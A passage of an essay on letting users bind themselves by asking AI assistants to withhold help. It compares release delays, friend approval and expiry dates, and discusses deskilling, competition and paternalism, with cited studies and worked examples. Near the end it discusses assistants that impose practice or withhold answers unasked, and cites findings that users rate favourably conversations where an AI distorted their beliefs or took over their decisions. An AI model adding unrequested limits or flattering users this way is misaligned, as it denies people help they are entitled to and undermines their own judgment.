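Beeminder, an online service on which people commit to goals with money at stake, is less strict. According to its *What is the akrasia horizon?*, users can make a goal easier, take a break, quit or lower their stake whenever they like, but the change takes effect a week later. ("Akrasia" means acting against one's own better judgment.) Beeminder says this lets people change their minds for considered reasons but not on impulse.

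Beeminder chose a one-week delay partly by guessing. It cites a study in which people who ordered groceries for the next day bought more ice cream and fewer vegetables than people who ordered for the following week, and it admits that the rest was "raw guesswork". In an older post, it called the evidence scant. The company says the delay has helped its users over the years, but it is describing a product it sells.

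The delay also fails to bind someone who is a week ahead on her goal. She can ask to quit and stop work immediately, because what she has already done will keep her on track until the release takes effect. Beeminder accepts this because anyone that disciplined hardly needs the service.

| Scheme | Getting in | Getting out | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch self-binding directive | A capacity check and three signatures | The same procedure again | The patient, if a doctor finds her competent and the others sign |
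| Gamstop | A few minutes online | Impossible during the term, then a phone call and 24 hours | The gambler, once the term is over |
| Beeminder | Setting a goal and a stake | Seven days' wait | The user |

If the student's numbers are a guide, a commitment should be fairly easy to set up and much harder to undo. Gamstop follows that principle, but the Dutch law doesn't. Few patients have a directive, perhaps partly because making one takes work, though it seems right to require that work for a document that lets doctors treat them by force.

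### "Not now, ask me next time"

People can also revoke a commitment little by little, without deciding to. In *Not Now, Ask Later* (2021), Kovacs and colleagues analysed logs from more than 8,000 users of HabitLab, a platform that helps people spend less time online. Users chose how demanding its interventions should be, and they typically began with hard ones and moved to easier ones over time.

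However, many of them seemed to think this was temporary. They repeatedly chose to be asked again on their next visit how demanding HabitLab should be.

Present bias would produce this pattern. Being strict is unpleasant now and looks sensible for next time, but when next time comes, it is unpleasant again. Someone who is naive in O'Donoghue and Rabin's sense could put off being strict for months, each time expecting to be strict the next time. But there are more innocent explanations. Some users may have broken their habit and no longer needed help. Others may have picked "ask me next time" just to keep the option open, with no real plan to use it.

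Beeminder's makers describe the same optimism in their users, but there it helps keep the commitment in place. They say users always want their goal to be easier "just for today", which the delay doesn't allow, and always expect to do better by next week. So users leave next week's goal as it is. HabitLab's users were just as hopeful about the future, but they could change what happened that same day.

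This counts against having the chatbot ask the student to renew her rule each evening. If she has already sat down to work, the effort is immediate, and she may well answer "not tonight, but ask me tomorrow". The question would help if the work still seemed some way off, so Sunday is a safer day to ask.

### Why a release delay works

Suppose the student has a short exercise to do every evening, with the same payoffs and β of 0.5 as before. Her chatbot will lift the rule whenever she asks, but only from the next day.

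| What she decides on Thursday night | Working | Taking the answer | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday's exercise, if release were instant | −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | the answer |
| Friday's exercise, with release from tomorrow | 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | working |

She would like the answer to Thursday's exercise, but it is too late to request it. She can only lift the rule for Friday's. The effort and reward of Friday's exercise are both in the future, so working is worth 2 against 1, as it was on Sunday, and she leaves the rule in place. On Friday night she may wish she had asked, but by then she can only lift the rule for Saturday.

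The delay keeps her from getting the answer, but it doesn't make her work, because she could do nothing instead. If doing nothing is worth 0, she will prefer it to working alone, which is worth −1. And if she foresees on Thursday that she will do nothing on Friday, she will ask for the release after all, because getting the answer is worth 1.

So the delay has to be combined with something else, which might be a grade. If skipping the exercise means a loss of 3 later, doing nothing is worth −1.5 on the night, and she works. Hints, which her rule still allows, might also be enough. If they reduce the effort from 6 to 4.5, working is worth −4.5 + 5 = 0.5, which beats doing nothing. With an instant switch the same hints wouldn't be enough, because she could get the answer that night, which is worth 1.

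The delay before a student is released from the commitment has to be long enough that the effort of working without help no longer feels immediate. If the whole evening feels like "now" to her, an hour is too short. Only the unpleasantness of waiting would then deter her, and it would have to match that of about an hour of frustrating work. A night is probably long enough for daily exercises. Beeminder's one-week delay is safer but makes everyone wait longer. A developer could test this by randomly assigning students different delays and counting how many still asked to be released.

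A delay before revocation takes effect works less well for a single large program that isn't due for two weeks. On Thursday, she would rather write it tomorrow than write it tonight or get the AI's answer tomorrow, so she puts it off. On Friday she does the same. The rule is still in force, but she has made no progress on the program.

### Where a delay fails

The student with the food bank needs her program by seven on Friday morning, so a release that arrives after that is useless to her. Any delay long enough to hold a tempted student to the commitment overnight is too long for someone who needs the code that night.

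The student who has switched to biology will be released, but only after a delay. If she asks on Wednesday evening and the delay is one night, she may waste an evening on loops she no longer cares about. With Beeminder's one-week delay she could waste seven evenings, and with Gamstop's shortest term, half a year. She loses more time as the delay gets longer, whereas the tempted student gains almost nothing more once the effort feels distant. This is a good reason to keep the delay as short as will work.

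Another chatbot is a more serious problem, because it offers the answer immediately. Some evidence suggests that people don't always go elsewhere when a tool restrains them. *Conservation of Procrastination* (Kovacs, Gregory and colleagues, 2019) found that when HabitLab intervened more often on one goal, people spent no more time on other applications, and sometimes less, and they didn't shift between browser and phone. But those applications, like the YouTube videos, were distractions, whereas another chatbot offers a finished program.

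Gamstop deals with this by covering every licensed company. To copy it, AI developers would have to share a list of people who had asked to be refused help, and what kind of help each had named. That would mean sharing a lot of private information for the sake of some programming exercises, and the list wouldn't cover a model running on the student's own laptop.

A strict tool can also drive people away. Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2018), in *Rotating Online Behavior Change Interventions Increases Effectiveness But Also Increases Attrition*, found that HabitLab saved people more time when it kept changing its interventions, but more of them uninstalled it. Adding a timely explanation of the changes halved the attrition. A chatbot that holds the student to her rule should probably also remind her that she wrote it and tell her when she can be free of it. Otherwise she may mistake the refusal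 for a fault or a company policy and leave for good.

### Five ways out, compared

A developer could build at least five ways to revoke the commitment into an AI assistant. The comparison below is analysis that has not been tested in practice. It applies the student's numbers and the experience of the existing schemes to the three versions of the student, all of whom ask for the complete program on Thursday night.

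| Design | Tempted student | Student who has switched to biology | Student with the food bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant switch | Gets the code | Free at once | Gets the code in time |
| Stated reason | May stop to think, but can invent a reason | Free at once | Gets the code in time |
| Release delay | Held for the night | Free the next day | Gets the code too late |
| Release by a chosen person | Held, unless the friend gives in | Free once the friend replies | Gets the code if the friend is awake |
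| Fixed expiry with renewal | Held until Sunday | Free on Sunday without asking | Gets the code too late |

The instant switch, which the adult study modes use, is ideal for two of the three students but doesn't help the one who wanted the commitment most. It can also leave someone who makes a reasonable exception without protection they still need. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed eleven computer users for *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*. Eight had tried productivity tools such as website blockers, and seven of those eight were dissatisfied. One had turned off a blocker to study and then got distracted. This is another reason for the chatbot to lift a rule for only one program at a time.

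Having to state a reason makes revoking the commitment slightly harder and gives the chatbot something to check. As she types, the tempted student might notice that her only reason is wanting to go to bed. Choi and colleagues offer some support for mild measures like this. They built an AI assistant that compared a person's screen with what she had said she meant to do, and sent her reminders she could dismiss. In a three-week trial with 22 people, participants were off task about 10% of the time with this assistant and about 17% with a simpler reminder, although an AI model made these estimates. Reminders probably work better on someone who has drifted onto YouTube than on someone who knows what she is asking for and why she shouldn't.

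The friend in the fourth design knows things the chatbot can't. He may know that the food bank exists, or that the student has been talking about biology since Tuesday. The Russian nobleman chose this design when he made his wife's consent the only way to revoke his gift. The design also makes the penalty immediate. The unpleasantness of a phone call at midnight only has to be greater than 2 to deter the tempted student, while that of an awkward conversation on Friday would have to be greater than 4. But the friend may be asleep, or too kind to refuse. If the student names two friends, it is more likely that one will be awake, but she will ring the kinder one.

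A fixed expiry date is the easiest way to deal with people who change their minds and forget about the rule. Gamstop's ban continues if the gambler does nothing, which makes sense because forgetting could cost him his savings. A rule against helping a student with programming should end unless she renews it, or it could still apply when she runs a bakery and only wants to print labels. A student who is still tempted to ask for help will probably renew the rule if offered the choice on Sunday, when the week's work is still ahead of her, but she shouldn't be offered it when she asks for help on Thursday.

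A combination would work better than any of the five alone. The rule could end every Sunday unless she renews it, and an ordinary request for release could take effect the next morning. In an emergency, the chatbot could help at once with the one program she names and message her chosen friend. The biology student would lose one evening at most, the food bank would get its program, and the tempted student could get her code only by inventing an emergency that her friend would hear about.

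She might well do that, so a developer may want to limit the emergency exit to perhaps two uses a term. But a present-biased student is likely to use them up too soon. On Thursday night, using one is worth 2 to her, the difference between taking the answer and working. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a real emergency later in the term, in which the exit would save her 6. Keeping it is then worth only 0.5 × 0.3 × 6 = 0.9 to her that night, so she uses it, and she may have none left when the food bank's program crashes.

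The message to a friend is a better safeguard because it takes an honest student almost no effort. She can tell him about the food bank in one sentence, and he may offer to help. A tempted student has to make up a food bank and remember it the next time her friend asks.

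## Whom does voluntary binding leave unprotected?

A good way out of a commitment helps only people who have made one. The student wrote her rule because she wanted to be able to program, expected to be tempted on Thursday, and had time for a slow evening. Many people don't meet all three conditions, and they may lose a skill without ever asking a chatbot to withhold help.

Self-binding answers the paternalism objection by leaving alone anyone who doesn't choose it. This makes it a weak answer to the worry about enfeeblement, which concerns people in general. If a quarter of users restrict their AI and the rest gradually become unable to work without it, nobody has been restricted against their will, but most of the loss Russell wanted to prevent has still happened.

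Some of that loss may not matter. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI assistants can disempower people, gives the example of losing the ability to navigate by the stars while gaining GPS. It considers a lost skill disempowering only if the person needed it to perceive the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. By this standard, the biologist loses nothing important if she never learns to write a loop, but someone who can't tell whether an argument is sound without asking a chatbot has lost a great deal.

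### People who never make the earlier request

Someone who is naive about her present bias sees no need to bind herself. But even a person who predicts her own behaviour perfectly can miss the danger, because there may be no lapse to predict. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which is about medical training, describes deskilling as the slow accumulation of a doctor's decisions to hand tasks to the AI. Each decision may be reasonable and even efficient, but together they wear away her skill.

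Suppose each case that a doctor hands over to an AI saves her ten minutes and reduces her remaining fluency by a thousandth. Each case looks worth handing over. After 300 of them, she has saved 50 hours and lost about a quarter of her fluency, since 0.999³⁰⁰ is about 0.74. She may or may not think the time saved was worth the loss, but she never had an occasion to consider it, and she did nothing on any single day that she would have wanted to forbid herself.

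*AI as Teammate* is fairly optimistic about this kind of loss, because performance assessments can reveal it and the obvious remedy is to start practising again. But someone would have to assess her without the AI, and many employers have no reason to do that.

The people who hand over the most work may also be unlikely to bind themselves. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, ran an experiment in which adults in the UK practised fractions, most of them with an AI assistant. Participants who had little confidence in their ability to do the task alone asked for complete answers more often, as did those who took less pleasure in effortful thinking. A student who doubts that she could ever write the program may see little point in promising to try. (Some of the unconfident participants were probably just worse at fractions, so low confidence may not be what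 made them ask.)

Self-binding does nothing for people who don't want to keep a skill, and that seems right as far as their own good is concerned. But sometimes other people depend on the skill. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) warns that a workplace can seem to perform well with AI while its staff lose the ability to take over when the system fails. A hospital that makes its doctors do some examinations without AI, so that they can cope with a failure, is protecting patients. The requirement is no more paternalistic than making doctors wash their hands, and the hospital doesn't have to show that they want to keep the skill.

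The hardest case is a person who used to want the skill and stopped wanting it because she relied on AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* warns that sustained use may erode motivation as well as ability, though its experiments lasted minutes and can't show that. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* describes workers who increasingly defer to the AI, hesitate to use their own judgment and check less. Their professional identity begins to erode as the AI takes over the tasks that gave their work meaning.

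Imagine a translator who would once have been ashamed to send out a machine's draft. After five years of correcting such drafts, she no longer thinks of herself as someone who translates. She has no wish to translate by hand, so she won't ask an AI to withhold help. If she had written a rule when she started, under Franklin-Hall's test it would no longer bind her, because it expresses values she no longer has.

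The same test released the student who switched to biology, but she had found something she cared about more, while the translator's wish faded only because she stopped acting on it. That alone doesn't make the translator's earlier wish the authentic one, because people often lose interest this way without any AI. A man who gives up chess when his children are born, and later finds that he doesn't miss it, hasn't lost his true self.

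Self-binding can help the translator only if she does it early, while she still cares. She could tell the AI to suggest, once a year, that she spend a week translating by hand before deciding whether to go on without the skill. If she finds the week tedious, she has better grounds for giving up translation.

### When colleagues don't hold back

Some people foresee the loss, want to avoid it, and have the willpower to go without help, but would lose too much by doing so. Suppose Leila and Jonas are junior programmers competing for one promotion, which is worth 10 to each of them. Whoever delivers more code gets it, and if they deliver the same amount, each has an even chance. Staying in practice is worth 3 to each of them, but it requires doing some of the work without AI and therefore delivering less. Leila's payoffs are as follows, and Jonas's are the same with the roles reversed.

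| | Jonas uses AI for everything | Jonas does some work without it |
|---|---|---|
| Leila uses AI for everything | 5 | 10 |
| Leila does some work without it | 3 | 8 |

Whatever Jonas does, Leila is better off by 2 if she uses AI for everything. Jonas is in the same position, so both do it and each ends up with 5. If both had held back, each would have had 8.

Leila has no present bias in this example. A lock on her own chatbot would only guarantee her 3. She wants a restriction that applies to Jonas as well, so a chatbot could offer the two of them a rule that takes effect only once both agree.

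That might work for two people, but their company has competitors too. Sharma and colleagues expect people to have to compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with AIs acting alone, and such teams may beat unaided workers because they are more efficient. They worry that the winning teams' work may fit human values less well, but the same competitive pressure would fall on a company that gave its programmers time to practise.

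The example would end differently if practice benefited Leila sooner. She might catch mistakes in the AI's code that Jonas misses, and her manager might notice. A company that needs people who can work when the AI fails could also set aside an afternoon a week for everyone to program without it. Leila could then practise without falling further behind Jonas.

Suppose seven of the company's ten programmers want such an afternoon and three don't. Schelling asks but doesn't answer whether a majority may ban dessert in the dining room, or cigarettes throughout the country, "not to keep others from eating or smoking but to discipline themselves".

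Leila's colleagues have a better case than the diners. People who want help resisting dessert can choose a restaurant that doesn't serve it, without stopping anyone else from eating cake. Schelling lists this choice among the ways people manage themselves. The seven programmers have no such option, because each of them falls behind anyone who carries on as before.

The rule isn't paternalistic towards the other three if the majority adopts it only to end the race. It may still be unfair to them, since they give up something they want to solve a problem they don't have. This is a reason to restrict as little as possible. A restriction of one afternoon a week would burden the three much less than a ban, and the company could stop counting that afternoon's output towards promotion. But if some of the seven vote for the rule because they think Jonas ought to be a proper programmer, the rule is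 paternalistic even though a majority voted for it.

### Commitments that others can demand

The objection to letting people bind themselves by law that Schelling finds most appealing is that others may coerce them into "voluntary" restrictions. He describes a Los Angeles judge who offered a mother convicted of welfare fraud probation instead of six months in jail if she agreed to be sterilized. Schelling points out that her choice was free only if the judge would have given her the same six months had her childbearing not been at issue, and he doubts that the judge would have.

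The same question helps with a compulsory study mode. If a university gives every student an ordinary chatbot with an optional lock, a student who uses the lock has bound herself, because she could have kept the chatbot unlocked. If the university instead takes away the ordinary chatbot and offers a new account to students who sign a form "choosing" study mode, the restriction looks self-imposed, but the university created the situation that made them sign.

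The university may have good reasons for a compulsory study mode. It teaches programming, and perhaps it wants coursework to reflect what students can do. It should defend the restriction on those grounds, so that students who disagree can argue with the people who imposed it. If the university instead claims that students consented, it presents the restriction as their own choice and leaves them nobody else to challenge.

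Even voluntary binding can also become compulsory once people can prove that they have bound themselves. Schelling expects employers, parole boards, spouses and "even school admissions officers" to demand such proof when it is available. He compares this to lie detector tests in American companies, where refusing to take one "voluntarily" looked like admitting you had something to hide.

If a chatbot could certify that a student had kept her hints-only rule all term, and master's programmes began asking for the certificate, a student who had needed quick answers because she worked nights would look like a cheat. Her classmates would adopt the rule to get the certificate, so their requests for it on Sunday would no longer be good evidence of what they value, and the chatbot would have a much weaker reason to refuse them answers on Thursday.

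Developers could make this less likely by not issuing certificates and by letting only the user and the friend she chose see her record. An employer who wants to know whether an applicant can program doesn't need it, since he can give her a test without AI.

### Children

Schelling sets children aside in half a sentence, saying they are too young to make contracts. Parents and teachers already decide many things for children, including whether they may use a calculator, so they don't need a child's prior request to restrict AI help, though the restriction should still be good for the child.

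Another reason to be stricter with children, unrelated to their willpower, is to leave them more choices later. An adult who can program can choose whether to keep the skill, but a child who never learns it won't have that choice, so a rule that makes her practise gives her more options. This argument is convincing for reading and arithmetic, but less so for a fifteen-year-old who wants help building a game at the weekend.

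The British government has already made this kind of decision for schools in England. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025) contains safety standards for AI products in schools and colleges, and the department added a section on cognitive development in January 2026. According to Connected by Data's *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* (2026), the department expects products to help students learn step by step rather than give final answers or full solutions by default. In the department's *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*, the minister says that the standards prevent AI from substituting for cognitive development.

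Connected by Data adds that pupils had raised the idea of a "schools mode". So some of them may want the restriction, perhaps for the same reason as Leila, but the school can impose it without their consent. The standards also cover colleges, which teach adults as well as teenagers, and an adult can object to the rule in a way that a ten-year-old can't.

A school can't control which AI tools pupils use at home. Estonia's national programme, AI Leap, gives upper secondary schools a chatbot that asks questions instead of supplying solutions. Apolitical's *AI Leap* reports that between 64% and 90% of Estonian students were already using commercial tools such as ChatGPT for schoolwork. The e-Governance Academy, an Estonian organisation, asks why a student would choose the harder tool when another gives the answer instantly. In a pilot at ten schools in late 2025, students said they enjoyed and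 trusted the programme's chatbot more. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show which tool they would use when a homework deadline is close.

### Changing what assistants do by default

Writers on deskilling mostly propose changing the assistant for everyone, so that nobody has to ask. *Brainrot* recommends "critical AI feedback", in which the AI sometimes has the user carry out a step, check a fact or narrow down her request. In one example, a user asks DeepSeek for a recipe. The chatbot normally gives a long answer, but when instructed to protect the user's thinking skills, it asks questions she may have to check her fridge to answer. *Brainrot* also suggests that developers reward such behaviour when training their models.

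The same paper proposes that assistants notice when someone relies on them too much and suggest a break. It predicts that many people will ignore the suggestion, including those who, like Leila, have an incentive to over-rely on AI. This is partly why it favours enforced quotas. It notes that chatbots already stop answering for several hours when users of free plans reach a limit, though the companies do this for financial reasons.

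*Brainrot* gives only a few toy examples of its feedback, but Maier and colleagues tested something similar with 704 people. Their assistant explained how to approach each fraction problem and gave the complete answer only if the participant explicitly asked for it. After each practice problem, some participants saw a short note that described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding. Others earned more points for correct answers if they had used less help. Everyone then took a test without AI.

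| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the complete answer | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points for using less help | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Maier and colleagues conclude that feedback reduced requests for answers and improved test scores, while the points did neither. The evidence for better scores is weak. The researchers had predicted an improvement and checked only for that, and a two-sided statistical test would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. People who received feedback also scored about the same as people who had practised without AI, so the feedback may only have prevented a small loss from using AI. Participants took the test right after practice, so their scores don't show whether any benefit lasted.

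The feedback made people less likely to ask for complete answers repeatedly, but didn't stop them from asking at least once. After asking for one complete answer, participants asked for the next one 70% of the time without feedback and 56% of the time with it. The researchers found no sign that feedback worked less well for unconfident people, which matters because a commitment device helps only those who seek it out.

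Developers may hesitate to add such prompts if users dislike them. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, studied conversations that users of its chatbot Claude had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users rated conversations more favourably than average when the AI might have distorted their beliefs, made value judgments for them or taken over a personal decision.

The ratings covered whole conversations, so they don't show that users would have liked a more cautious reply less. An important exception was conversations where users had acted on the AI's words and there were signs, often including regret, that the actions didn't fit their values. Ratings for these were well below average. None of this was about losing a skill, but a student might likewise give a thumbs up to finished code and regret it in the exam. A company that trains its models on such ratings would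 mostly get the rating she gave before the exam.

Maier and colleagues want feedback like theirs to be on by default in general-purpose assistants, without users having to choose a learning mode. An assistant might tell a student that it has just solved her fifth integration problem of the week, and offer practice on the step it keeps doing for her. There is a good case that this respects her choice, since she already has the solution and can ignore the offer. Every assistant also needs a default, and answering at once is as much a designer's decision as asking a question first. And if the student didn't know how often she asked, the feedback gives her a reason to write a rule of her own.

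But the designer has still decided that practice matters. The biologist who wants a script gets a monthly remark about the skill she isn't building. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI which substitutes its own value judgments for the user's risks disempowering her, however well-intentioned it is. A note that only reports how many answers she requested is fairly safe from this criticism, but one that also says what this means for her development is less so. An assistant that makes her attempt the problem before it will help is again treating her like a child who has to tie her own shoelace.

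Maier and colleagues try to avoid this by fitting the default to the user's purpose. They would have the assistant complete a tax return, but explain the relevant concept first when someone pastes in a maths problem she wants to learn from. The assistant then has to guess whether she wants to learn or just wants the answer.

The AI could instead ask people, the first time they bring it a programming problem, whether they want to learn to solve such problems themselves. It would follow their answer and ask again after a few months. The biologist would say no, and the AI would write her scripts. A student who had never thought about her skills would have to think about them once, while she could still decide either way. Leila would probably say yes, then change the setting as soon as she saw how much code Jonas was delivering.
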